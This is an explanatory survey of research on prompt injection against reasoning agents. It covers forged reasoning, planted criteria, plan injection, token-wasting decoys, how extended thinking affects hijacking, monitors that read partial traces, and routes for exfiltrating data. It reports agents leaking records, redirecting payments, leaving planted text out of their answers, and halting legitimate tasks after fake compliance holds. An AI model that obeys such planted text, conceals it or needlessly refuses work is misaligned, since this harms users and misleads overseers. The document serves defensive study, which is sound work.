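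*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with eight kinds of attack on agents, including false prerequisites and planted criteria. With no added defense, 28.8% of the benchmark's 320 attacks succeeded. That figure pools all eight kinds, so it doesn't show how well these two work.

### Faking a check

Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, studied forged reasoning, which they call thought injection, in two experiments. In the first, a direct attack in a single message, the system prompt contained 150 fictional customer records and rules against sharing personal data. The attacker's message contained a short forged thought followed by a request for the data. Many of the thoughts were claims that the model had already verified the user or that session notes recorded full access. Others were appeals to an administrator's authority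 or arguments that disclosure would do no harm.

Three open-weight models each received 100 messages containing a forged thought. Each model was given every message ten times with reasoning tags, the markers that open and close a section of reasoning, and ten times without them, for a total of 6,000 runs. The models leaked data in 8.6–11.7% of runs, whereas they had refused every request in earlier trials without a forged thought.

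The effect of the tags depended on the model. They raised the leak rate from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 9.8% to 13.5% on Qwen3.8-27B. On Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the rate was 11.8% without tags and 10.6% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the increase on GLM came from messages that imitated the structure of a reasoning section, such as by nesting one section inside another.

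Of the 629 runs that leaked, 68% exposed data only in the final answer, 11% in both the answer and the trace, and 21% only in the trace. A user or monitor checking only the answer would miss the last group. But the scoring counted any complete value from a record as a leak, even if the model copied an account number into its reasoning and then refused to share it. Such a leak does harm only if someone else can read the trace.

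Illendula and colleagues warn that stripping the tags can move leaks into the trace, because trace-only leaks made up a larger share of all leaks without tags. In counts calculated from their percentages, trace-only leaks rose from 18 to 33 on Qwen3.8-27B when the tags were stripped, but fell from 19 to 11 on GLM-5.3-Flash.

An attacker can also stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks by falsely reporting that a check has failed. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted a fake compliance hold in the documents for 51 legitimate tasks. Xiao counted a task as stopped if the agent completed it without the hold but not with it. The share of tasks stopped was lowest on gemini-3-flash, at 10%, and highest on gpt-5.4, at 27%. When Xiao also told the agents to put caution first, the share rose to 86% for gemini-3-flash, 65% for deepseek-v4-pro and 41% for gpt-5.4. Gemini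 still completed 96% of the tasks that had no fake hold, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the weakness.

Telling the agents to check warnings against official records helped, at least when each source also had a label showing how far to trust it. On 15 document tasks, completion rose from 13–33% under the cautious prompt to 73–100%. On a set of publishing tasks, gpt-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. For the contractor, a fake hold on the delivery schedule might keep the late deliveries out of the summary.

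### Adding a goal in the model's own voice

An early way to add a goal was to tamper with an agent's plan. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) describes "plan injection", in which the attacker inserts steps that the planning model could plausibly have written itself. Each step looks like a reasonable continuation of the one before. For example, a recipe search might lead to finding nearby restaurants, then looking up the user's address, then sending that address to the attacker's site.

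The attack in Illendula and colleagues' second experiment required only a poisoned document. An agent in an isolated set of containers was asked to summarize a business document containing text meant to make it do one of two other tasks. The first was to open a reverse shell, a connection through which a remote computer can run commands on the agent's machine, so that the attacker could read secret files. The second was to copy a code repository, insert a backdoor and upload the result. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent completed the attacker's task, and a person reviewed every transcript.

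The researchers wrote the planted text in three voices. For the user voice, they presented the malicious task as a security exercise with numbered steps. For the target's own voice, they openly gave the target model that exercise and copied the reasoning it produced. For the third voice, they used the other model's reasoning on the same exercise. They ran each combination 50 times with tags and 50 times without, for 1,200 runs in all. The table shows the rate without tags in brackets.

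| Voice of the planted text | MiniMax-M2.5, reverse shell | MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | GLM-5.2, reverse shell | GLM-5.2, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax reasoning | 42% (8%) | 50% (10%) | 0% (0%) | 2% (0%) |
| GLM reasoning | 20% (6%) | 14% (2%) | 16% (2%) | 0% (0%) |
| User | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The comparison between tagged and untagged text is the cleanest because the words were identical. On MiniMax, removing the tags from text written in the model's own reasoning style cut success to about a fifth. Tags weren't enough on their own, since text written in the user's voice failed in all 400 runs, half of which had tags. The drop on MiniMax complicates the view that models recognize their reasoning by style alone.

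Transfer between the models was weak and mostly went one way. GLM's reasoning worked on MiniMax in up to 20% of runs, while MiniMax's reasoning worked on GLM once in 200 runs. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing which model an agent uses. Both models have open weights, so anyone can run them and copy their reasoning. The mail assistant's contractor might find copying harder if the provider hides the reasoning trace.

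Text copied from the target's reasoning contained the target's own plan for carrying out the task as well as its voice, so the gap between 42% and 0% can't be attributed to voice alone. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two. GLM's reasoning also contained a plan and still did worse on MiniMax than MiniMax's own, but this is only weak evidence that voice matters, because the two plans may have differed in quality. The rewriting experiment by Ye and colleagues is better evidence for the effect of style, though only in chat.

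The reviewers also recorded whether the agent's final answer mentioned the planted text. When the text was in the target's own voice and had tags, the answer did not mention it in 68–71% of MiniMax runs and 90–100% of GLM runs. For text in the user's voice, the figure was 0–18%. These percentages include failed attacks. GLM's final answer left out the reverse-shell text in all 50 runs with tags, but GLM carried out the attack in only eight of them, so most of those omissions would have hidden a failed attack.

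Tags made silence more common for MiniMax-style text, raising it from 22% to 92% on GLM's reverse-shell task. For GLM-style text planted on MiniMax, silence was slightly less common with tags than without. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models why an item was missing from a list. The models' answers gave the absurd reason in their trace only 1–18% of the time, and usually gave an unrelated explanation instead.

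### Corrupting the criteria

A model can do the task it was given and still reach the attacker's preferred answer. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, use that name for attacks in which the task stays the same and the planted text does not command an answer or a new task, but the model's answer still changes. For example, a note in an email might claim that only messages with active links now count as spam. A filter that applies this rule will let through spam without links.

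The Criteria Attack automates the choice of rule. A helper model reads labeled examples and lists reasons for each label, and a clustering step reduces these to 20 typical reasons per task. Given a spam email, the helper model looks for typical signs of spam that the email lacks. It can nearly always find some, because these signs are rules of thumb and few emails show all of them. It then writes a passage that presents the missing signs as the official rules, checks the email against them, and concludes that the email isn't spam.

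Liu and colleagues tested this attack on spam, toxic comments and film reviews, counting only inputs that the model had classified correctly beforehand. It changed the answer in 78–93% of cases on Qwen3-4B and 94–96% on Gemma-3-27B. Adding warnings to the prompt made almost no difference on Gemma, but such a warning cut the success rate of a different attack, which told Gemma to abandon the task, from 100% to 2% on film reviews.

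They also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two defenses that train a model to ignore instructions in its data. Against StruQ, the Criteria Attack succeeded 47–59% of the time and beat every attack that tried to replace the task. Against SecAlign, it succeeded 15% of the time on toxic comments, 23% on reviews and 55% on spam. The strongest task-replacing attack did equally well on toxic comments and reached 85% on spam. So the claim that these defenses are especially vulnerable to corrupted criteria is well supported for StruQ but only partly supported for SecAlign.

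To check that the model was still doing its original task, the researchers added minor instructions to the system prompt, such as giving the answer in a particular format. Under the Criteria Attack, Gemma followed three of the four instructions 98% of the time. It followed the fourth 76% of the time, compared with 69% without an attack. Under the task-replacing attacks, it followed each instruction at most 49% of the time. A monitor that looks for an abandoned task would therefore have little evidence of the Criteria Attack.

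Much of the attack's power comes from its fake reasoning. When the passage contained only the false rules, success on Qwen3-4B fell to 35–62%. The full passage ends by stating the wrong answer, so it nearly tells the model what to say, though not as a command. The experiments also tested single classifications by models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, not longer tasks such as an agent reading a week of mail.

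In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a related weakness in agents and in simpler language tasks. Their attacks do contain instructions, but the requested output is close to a correct answer, such as a workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. On all seven models they tested, these attacks succeeded more often than attacks with a fixed, unrelated target. The gap was largest for factual errors in language tasks, at 9 to 36 percentage points. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist injection, 3% of the fixed-target attacks succeeded, compared with 37% of those aimed at a factual error, with three attempts allowed in each case.

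The program that wrote these attacks saw the user's request and an acceptable answer, so it knew more than the contractor would. But the contractor needs only a small change, such as a different date for one delivery, and can guess that the summary will include the delivery date.

### Changing how much the model reasons

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, February 2025) introduced an attack that makes the model do unnecessary reasoning but leaves its answer correct. The attacker plants a decoy problem in a web page or file, along with a pretext for solving it, such as a minor change to the answer's wording that depends on the solution. The user sees a normal reply, and whoever pays for the model also pays for the extra hidden reasoning.

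The best decoy problems are long rather than difficult. Three early reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that puzzles with many small, easily verified steps lead a model to keep checking and backtracking.

On OpenAI's o1, a decoy raised reasoning from 570 to 7,150 tokens on one set of questions and from 160 to 7,440 on another, with no loss of accuracy. The decoy added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, but the second increase was 46 times rather than 13 because those questions were easier and took fewer tokens without the decoy. In a revised version of the paper that includes newer models, Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Part of that rise may come from newer models reasoning longer in general. At the paper's price of $50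 per million tokens for Fable 5, 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents, so the attack matters mainly when it affects many requests.

The researchers also planted decoys in a skill, a package of instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. The effect varied widely between agents. Reasoning rose from 225 to 622 tokens in Claude Code and from 722 to 9,175 in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. The agents' code still passed every test.

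An attacker may be able to steer an agent's reasoning by changing only the tone of a document it retrieves. In *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, Zhou and Wang (2025) rewrote one of the five documents an agent retrieved, keeping its facts but changing its tone. A hesitant tone, full of remarks about fragmentary evidence, roughly doubled the tokens used by a simple GPT-4.1 agent and nearly tripled those used by one that critiques its own work. A tone of complete certainty made Qwen3-32B check less, and its accuracy in verifying claims fell from 72% to 55%. A detector trained on injected instructions flagged none of the rewritten documents. These results need replication, since according to the paper's appendix, details will follow "once the experiments are finalized".

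An attacker can also stop the model's reasoning altogether. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes planted text that interrupts a model's reasoning on math problems and leaves the user with an empty answer.

More recent work on driving up an agent's running costs has moved from the reasoning trace to the whole loop of tool calls. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) points out that the maximum length of one answer limits how many tokens OverThink can waste. Its attack uses a malicious tool that leads the agent through a long chain of calls before the task finishes. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) cite a peak 658-fold increase in output tokens from this attack.

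An attacker can also steer the model's reasoning through skills. In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) had a model rewrite 50 real skills to add plausible but needless analysis, checks and reports. Average token use rose 5 to 10 times across four combinations of agent and model. On one very simple task, GPT-5.5's cost rose from $0.21 to $5.41. For each task, the researchers tried about 20 versions of the skill and kept the most expensive run, so the averages reflect a persistent attacker.

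Zhang and colleagues studied a cost that grows even if the model reasons no longer than usual. Earlier tool results normally stay in the context, and the provider charges for them again on every call. If the initial prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, the total input over N calls is:

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and results of 5,000 tokens each, ten calls use 245,000 input tokens and twenty use 990,000. An attacker who controls a tool's results can therefore raise the bill by lengthening each result and giving the agent a reason to call the tool again. In the most extreme session, total input reached 14,293 times that of the first call. The most expensive session cost $3.40, compared with at most $0.025 in normal use.

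Deleting old tool results would avoid the repeated charge but also remove information the agent needs. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed only two after deletion, and 10 or 11 when the harness kept a compressed version.

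## Does longer reasoning make an agent safer or easier to hijack?

Experiments have found that longer reasoning protects some models from prompt injection and makes others easier to hijack. In early 2025, before those experiments, it looked like a defense. It can protect a model by giving it more chance to consider where an instruction came from, which a model that acts at once can rarely do. If the model first writes a few hundred words, it can go back to the project manager's request, notice that the contractor's paragraph contains a different instruction, and ignore that instruction.

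### The case for safety in 2025

In January 2025, OpenAI researchers tested the idea on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*). Their only intervention was to let the models reason for longer, and they measured how often each attack still worked. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what the attacks looked like.

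The test closest to an agent's work used web pages that each contained the answer to a factual question and planted instructions to output one fixed word instead. The attack succeeded more often with more planted instructions and less often with more reasoning. With enough reasoning, its success rate fell to zero in most settings. It also approached zero when the model read a series of web results with the planted text in the last one.

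Longer reasoning also helped against quite different attacks. When 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, they needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. These results stood out in a field that had made little progress. The paper quotes Nicholas Carlini as saying that researchers "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

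Zaremba and colleagues also found four exceptions:

- Reasoning helped little when the rule was ambiguous. Attackers who wanted harmful information could rephrase a request until the rules no longer clearly forbade it, however long the model reasoned.
- A little reasoning could be worse than almost none. When the attacker wanted the correct answer to a math problem multiplied by seven, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, apparently because the model couldn't carry it out. Success rose at first and fell only as reasoning grew further.
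- An attacker could tell the model to think less. This worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. A defender can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.
- Some runs were unusually long for their setting. At every level but the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length. The researchers suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, and call this "nerd sniping".

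The first requirement the paper lists for a robust model is the ability to separate its context into parts and tell data from instructions. The study did not address that ability, and later role experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that models are bad at it. In the study, longer reasoning made the model better at applying a clear rule. An order to output one odd word plainly breaks such a rule, but the contractor's request is harder to judge because it resembles office work.

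In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to 12 open-weight models. They controlled reasoning length with budget forcing. The software ends the reasoning and prompts for a final answer when the model reaches its token limit. If the model tries to stop early, the software appends "Wait" and the model continues.

Each test item contained a main instruction, some data, and an unrelated instruction inside the data. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the unrelated instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to their prompt, which told the models not to follow any instructions in the data. With a larger budget, the models had more chance to recall and apply that rule. A developer who leaves the rule out may therefore gain less from longer reasoning.

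### When the trace itself does the harm

The same study found the opposite when it counted a run as a failure if harmful text appeared anywhere in the reasoning trace, even if the final answer was correct. On this measure, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000.

A simple bound shows why length matters here. Suppose that each new token has a probability of at least p of being harmful, whatever came before it. The chance that all L tokens are harmless is then at most (1 − p)ᴸ, so:

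P(at least one harmful token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is 0.0001, the bound is about 1% for a trace of 100 tokens and about 80% for one of 16,000. Real traces may not have a constant minimum risk per token. Once a model has written that it will ignore the contractor's paragraph, the risk from each later token may drop to almost nothing. But a longer trace does not remove a harmful token that the model has already written.

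The bound applies to secrets in a trace that an attacker can read. If the mail assistant copies the price negotiations into a visible trace and then decides not to send them, the attacker already has them. A final action is different because the model can write out the planted instruction, reject it a few lines later, and send nothing. More reasoning gives the model more chances to write something harmful, but also more chances to reject it before acting, and the bound accounts only for the chances to write it. Wu and colleagues accept this, and note that people who inject instructions usually care about the final output, so the falling scores are less of a practical concern for injection than they look.

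Hiding the reasoning trace only partly protects its contents. In a contest the paper cites, participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Tool calls made during reasoning bring the problem back even if the trace stays hidden. The harness carries out each call as soon as the model writes it, and later reasoning can't take back a sent email. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open-weight models that they could write tool calls inside their reasoning. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the robustness of a Phi-4 reasoning model fell from 100% to about 87%. The test is preliminary because the models had no real tools and hadn't learned to call tools while reasoning, but it suggests that an agent's risk depends mainly on how many chances it has to act before it finishes reasoning.

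### One model, with thinking on and off

Many newer models let developers turn the reasoning trace on or off, usually with a setting called thinking. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is cleaner than comparing different models. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, ran five such models on AgentDojo with an attack that poses as a message from the user. Every run started just after the agent had read the planted text.

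| Model | Tasks | Attack success, thinking off | Attack success, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | All four task suites | 42% | 32% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and messaging | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and messaging | 62% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |

The Nemotron figure may be too low because the researchers counted any run that reached its token limit as a failed attack.

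In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that turning thinking on usually made attacks more successful, though they tested this on only one model, Qwen-Flash. Their own attack automatically searches for imitations of message markers that make planted text look like the next turns of the conversation. They ran it and three other attacks in each of AgentDojo's four suites, and success rose with thinking on in 14 of the 16 combinations. The largest rise, from 24% to 82%, was for a planted fake conversation in the messaging suite. The two drops, both under six percentage points, were in the same suite.

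Both studies tested the same attack on the same suite of banking tasks, with planted text that posed as the user. Thinking cut the attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 60% to 38% but raised it on Qwen-Flash from 33% to 66%. The studies counted success differently, so their rates aren't comparable. But thinking had opposite effects on two models from the same family, so the type of attack alone doesn't determine whether it helps.

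Company tests show that whether longer reasoning makes an agent safer or easier to hijack can also depend on the kind of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares three models with and without extended thinking, against attackers who adapt their text. Each cell in the table gives the attackers' success rate per attempt with no added safeguards, first without extended thinking and then with it.

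| Kind of work | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 31.6% → 18.3% | 0.7% → 0.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Operating a computer's screen | 19.0% → 41.8% | 35.4% → 28.0% | 20.0% → 17.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% → 20.5% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 0.5% → 0.3% |

With thinking, Sonnet 4.5 was safer when it wrote code, but attacks succeeded more than twice as often when it operated a screen. Opus 4.6 did slightly better with thinking in every test where it could improve. But on a separate tool-use benchmark, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed against Opus 4.6 rose from 14.8% to 21.7% with thinking. Anthropic was still investigating the cause when it published the card, but it could learn only a limited amount about the attacks because it had no access to the benchmark's scenarios or the model's outputs. It says the rise breaks with earlier Claude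 models, which thinking had made more robust, but its own figures for Sonnet 4.5 on screens and for both older models in the browser don't fit that description.

Some of these differences may be noise. When the attacker had 200 attempts at the screen tasks, success against Opus 4.6 was 85.7% without thinking and 78.6% with it. All the 200-attempt rates for screen tasks are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests there were only 14 goals, so the apparent benefit of thinking would come from a single goal. Attacks on the strongest models may also succeed too rarely for thinking to make much difference. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of a later Anthropic system card, single attempts on Claude Mythos Preview in computer use succeeded 0.39% of the time with standard thinking and 0.43% with extended thinking.

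### When does the agent decide?

The averages don't show whether an agent decides to follow planted text while reading it or later, while reasoning. Jia and colleagues measured this in October 2026 by rerunning agents many times from the same moment.

The experiment replayed recorded AgentDojo episodes up to the step at which the agent first saw the planted text. Each replay repeated the recorded tool calls to restore the simulated accounts and files, and the prompt was checked against the original byte for byte. The agent then ran freely to the end of the episode, eight times per episode with thinking off and usually four times with it on. A state here means the agent's situation when it reads the planted text. If every rerun from a state ends the same way, the outcome was fixed when the agent read the text, but if the endings differ, something decided the outcome later.

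The read-time share, V, summarizes this over all states:

V = Var[p(s)] / (m(1 − m))

Here p(s) is the probability that the agent follows the planted text from state s, and m is the average of p(s). The denominator is the total variance of the yes-or-no outcome, and the numerator is the part of that variance due to differences between states.

For example, an agent might comply 90% of the time in one state and 10% in another. The average is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. Each state is 0.4 from the average, so the variance between them is 0.16, and V is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. V would be 1 if the rates were 100% and 0%, and 0 if both were 50%, because then knowing the state would not help predict the outcome.

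Across all four suites, V for Qwen3-8B was 0.91 with thinking off and 0.62 with it on. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 0.22 to 0.38. The share of states whose reruns disagreed rose from 7% to 28%. V barely changed when the researchers used the thinking mode's randomness settings with thinking off, which suggests that the different settings in the two modes did not cause the drop.

Thinking also changed which states were dangerous. Across states, the agent's compliance rates with thinking on and off correlated at only 0.61, compared with 0.98 when only the randomness settings changed. A developer who finds the risky documents with thinking off may therefore miss some that are risky with it on.

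Not every model starts with a high V. With thinking off, V was 0.53 for Nemotron and 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For SmolLM3 it was 0.25 with thinking on or off, so most of its behavior was close to chance. In one run, SmolLM3 wrote that the planted request had nothing to do with its task, then transferred money to the attacker's account in its next tool call.

### How the decision forms

To see when the rest of the decision happens, Jia and colleagues took the states whose reruns had disagreed, cut each run's reasoning partway through, and had the agent continue from the cut four times. The determined share, D(f), is the fraction of the variance left open at read time that the reasoning before the cut has settled, where f is how much of the reasoning the agent has written. D is 0 if the text so far makes no difference to the outcome and 1 if every continuation from a given cut ends the same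 way.

For Qwen3-8B on the banking tasks, D was 0.36 at 30% of the reasoning, 0.55 at 50% and 0.62 at 70%. To find the share of all the variance that has been settled by then, add the part fixed at read time to the settled portion of the remainder:

V + (1 − V) × D(f)

On the banking tasks with thinking on, V was 0.66, meaning that about two-thirds of the outcome was already settled at the moment of reading. The first half of the reasoning settled about 55% of the remainder, bringing the total to 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.55, or about 0.85. (The paper reports 0.84, calculated from unrounded values.)

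The decision sometimes forms at an uneven pace. For Qwen3-14B, D was 0.30 at 30% of the reasoning and 0.32 at 50%, then rose to 0.66 at 70%.

This is good evidence that the reasoning helps produce the decision. Runs from one state begin with the same text and accounts, and can differ only in the words the model samples afterwards. When the researchers kept the first part of those words, the final action became more predictable, so the trace can't just be an explanation of a choice the model had already made. The experiment doesn't identify which words matter, or whether they matter because of their stated meaning.

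The evidence comes from one benchmark. Nearly all the models continued from episodes that Qwen3-8B had begun with thinking off, so they inherited a history they might not have produced. The cuts covered only the step at which the agent first read the planted text. In the messaging tasks, the agent often complied a few turns later, and part of the decision may form in those turns.

### What a monitor can learn from half a trace

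If the agent decides whether to follow a planted instruction while it reasons, another model that reads the trace might catch a hijack before the agent acts. Jia and colleagues gave such monitors the planted instruction and the agent's reasoning so far, and asked them to estimate the probability that the agent would comply.

Some files are riskier than others, so a monitor can do well by recognizing those files without detecting anything about the particular run. The researchers therefore compared runs from the same state and measured how often a monitor gave a higher score to a run that later complied than to one that later resisted. Guessing gets 0.5 on this measure, and so does any monitor that sees only the context, because both runs share it. The researchers used the four continuations to estimate the best possible result. On the banking tasks, it was 0.78 at 30% of the reasoning and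 0.88 at the halfway point.

The two weaker monitors, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4-flash without thinking, scored 0.50 and 0.53 at the 30% mark. They were significantly below the best possible score in all 15 comparisons. Three stronger monitors, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-v4-flash with thinking, were significantly below it in only 3 of 18. A weaker monitor can therefore miss a decision that is already detectable in the trace.

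Even strong monitors fail when the reasoning trace contains no sign that the agent will follow a planted instruction. In one banking run, the planted instruction was to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had searched for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear, without mentioning a password. It then changed the password in the original run and in all four continuations. Every monitor that read the reasoning scored this run near zero.

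A different kind of monitor caught it by letting the agent continue several times in a copy of the environment and having a judge read the resulting tool calls. With GPT-5 as the judge, the monitor came within 0.01 to 0.04 of the best possible score, even though GPT-5 was not told which instruction was planted. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap was 0.17 to 0.38, because GPT-4o often failed to distinguish calls that followed the planted instruction from calls the user had requested.

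The method needs four extra continuations and four judgments for every check, and a safe copy of the environment if the attack takes several turns. Checking the real tool call just before it runs is simpler and was almost perfectly accurate with a strong judge, but it doesn't allow earlier intervention. The researchers added the strong monitors and the simulated runs after the weak monitors had failed, so those results are exploratory.

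### Why one run per task is not enough

Many benchmarks run each combination of task and attack once. This works well for an agent whose outcome is fixed when it reads the injected text. With thinking off, two runs of the same task by the Qwen3 models, Nemotron or Llama-3.1 agreed 90–99% of the time. With thinking on, agreement fell to 65–94%.

The same delivery schedule might have no effect on the mail assistant one Friday and make it leak the negotiations the next, with no change to the file or the request. A security team would learn little from a single test that produced a clean summary. Jia and colleagues calculated how many runs a task needs before the majority result matches the more likely outcome 90% of the time. Qwen3-8B with thinking on needed 3 runs for banking, 7 for messaging and 11 for travel. Nemotron needed 17.

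The average over a whole suite is much more stable, because errors on single tasks partly cancel. It varied by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points between runs. That variation is small enough to trust Nemotron's rise from 6% to 51%, but a single run can still mislead about small effects. On the travel tasks, thinking lowered success on Qwen3-8B by 4.6 points, but 14% of simulated single-run comparisons showed an increase.

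Small tests can give conflicting results about whether thinking protects a model. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) reports two rounds of tests on a model called Sarvam-105B. In the pilot, attacks succeeded in 5 of 12 runs without thinking and 1 of 11 with it, which makes thinking look like a strong defense. In the follow-up, they succeeded in 2 of 12 runs without thinking and 3 of 12 with it.

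The arrangement of the context can change attack success as much as turning thinking on or off. When Jia and colleagues moved the tool descriptions from the system prompt to after the newest tool result, attack success on Qwen3-8B in the banking tasks fell from 48% to 29%, with thinking off in both cases. Two laboratories that arrange the context differently could therefore disagree about how safe the same model is.

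### Why reasoning might help one model and hurt another

Reasoning may help by giving the model more chance to notice that the planted text conflicts with the user's request. The gains that Wu and colleagues found fit this account, since their prompt supplied the rule that the planted text broke. A comparison of three attack wordings on Qwen3-8B also fits. Thinking reduced V by 0.25 when the planted text posed as the user, which leaves the agent with two requests that both look legitimate, but by only 0.06 when the text openly demanded that the agent ignore its earlier instructions. The agent wrote about as much reasoning in both cases, so length alone can't explain the difference.

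But noticing the planted text doesn't by itself protect an agent. In the banking states with mixed outcomes, most of the runs that complied had discussed the injection early in their reasoning, compared with nearly half of the runs that resisted. Runs that discussed it were, if anything, more likely to comply.

Once the model has noticed a conflict, further reasoning may also lead it to the wrong choice. In one banking run, the agent's reasoning trace shows that it treated the planted instruction as a note from the user and wavered between the two tasks. It then redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker's account. Attacks written as reasoning exploit the same weakness by supplying the conclusion in advance.

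Runs in which the model complied were also longer than those in which it resisted, and attacks likewise succeeded more often in unusually long o1 runs. Long deliberation might give the planted text more influence. But a confusing case could cause both the longer reasoning and the mistake, or the model might need more words to plan the attacker's task as well as the user's.

Reasoning also makes a model better at multi-step tasks, including those an attacker gives it. Deng and colleagues favor this explanation for Qwen-Flash. It also fits the early rise in attack success on o1-mini, when a little more reasoning enabled the model to multiply its answer by seven. It may also explain the results on the screen tasks, if Sonnet 4.5 needed extended thinking to complete the attacker's steps and the Opus models didn't. That is a guess, because the published rates don't separate cases where a model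 resisted the attack from cases where it tried to follow the attacker's instructions but failed.

Greater skill is a weaker explanation for why thinking made two models easier to hijack in the October 2026 study. Jia and colleagues counted partial compliance as success, including a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line, so getting the details right would add little to the score. A model still needs enough skill to make the tool call at all, and gaining that skill might explain part of Nemotron's rise from 6%. This is less plausible for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already complied 62% of the time with thinking off.

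Most likely, reasoning lets a model settle a conflict between instructions, and training determines which way it tends to settle it. This would explain why the same setting protects one model and exposes another, but it remains a hypothesis. Jia and colleagues say they showed where the decision happens, but not why thinking shifts it. They suggest reminding the agent of the user's task partway through its reasoning, while much of the decision is still open, but they have not tested this.

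## How does a hijacked agent leak what it has read?

Suppose the mail assistant has reasoned about the contractor's paragraph and accepted it as part of its job. The contractor can obtain the firm's price negotiations only if the assistant can both read them and send them out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out.

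### Removing one condition at a time

The mail assistant meets all three conditions, since it reads both private mail and outsiders' text and can send email.

If the developer let the assistant read only the delivery schedule, the paragraph could still trigger an email, but the email could contain only what the contractor already knew, not the private negotiations. The contractor could still misuse the manager's address. Microsoft (2025) warns that a hijacked assistant can send phishing links to colleagues, and that these pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the real account. The manager would also lose the weekly summary, which depends on the private mail.

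If the assistant read only text from inside the firm, the contractor could not give it instructions, which would prevent both the hijack and the theft. But this restriction is hard to apply to an assistant that reads incoming mail. Blocking outside files would remove the delivery dates the manager wants along with the planted paragraph.

If the assistant had no way to send data out, the paragraph could still make it look up the negotiations and copy them into the summary, but only the manager would see them. The contractor could distort the summary but would learn nothing. Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest condition to remove. Vendors have usually responded to reported leaks by closing the route the data took, but finding every route is difficult.

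Even an agent that meets all three conditions leaks only if the model complies. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports leak rates from 0% to 100% depending on the wording of the planted text, with a mean of 52%. Trying three wordings of a known trick succeeded about 96% of the time, while all 130 attempts to build an attack around a new trick failed. ChatGPT leaked nothing in all 48 valid trials, although the model leaked up to 100% of the time when the researchers reached it through its API. They couldn't tell what protected the product. The sample is also small, so a product that leaks 6% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of showing no leaks in 48 trials.

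### The ways out

Email is the most obvious way for the mail assistant to leak data, because its send-mail function accepts any recipient and any text. Allowing it to email only the manager would not necessarily prevent leaks. Willison describes how an attacker could exploit Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user's own inbox without approval. The emails could include images from an outside server, so data leaked when the user opened a message.

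A hijacked agent can leak data through a web address. An attacker who runs a website can have the agent add a secret to the end of one of the site's addresses. Web servers commonly log every address requested, so the attacker can read the secret in the log once the address is requested. If the agent has a browsing tool, it can make the request itself. Otherwise, it can put the address in its answer, as a link for the user to click or as an image that the user's browser loads automatically. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that even a plain link can leak data without a click in messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram, because they fetch a preview of it.

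A search query also leaves the user's machine, but it goes to the search service, so an attacker would normally have to run that service or see its records to read the query. OpenAI still checks both the searches its Deep Research agent makes and the pages the agent opens for private information.

Any tool that passes text to an outside service can leak data through its arguments. An agent can also leak data by saving a file. Saving a document is easy to undo, but if the contractor can open the shared folder, the agent leaks the negotiations as soon as it saves a copy there. Limiting the agent to approved services may not prevent leaks. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only listed domains, but the list included Anthropic's own, and Willison recounts that researchers got the agent to upload a user's files there, to an attacker's account.

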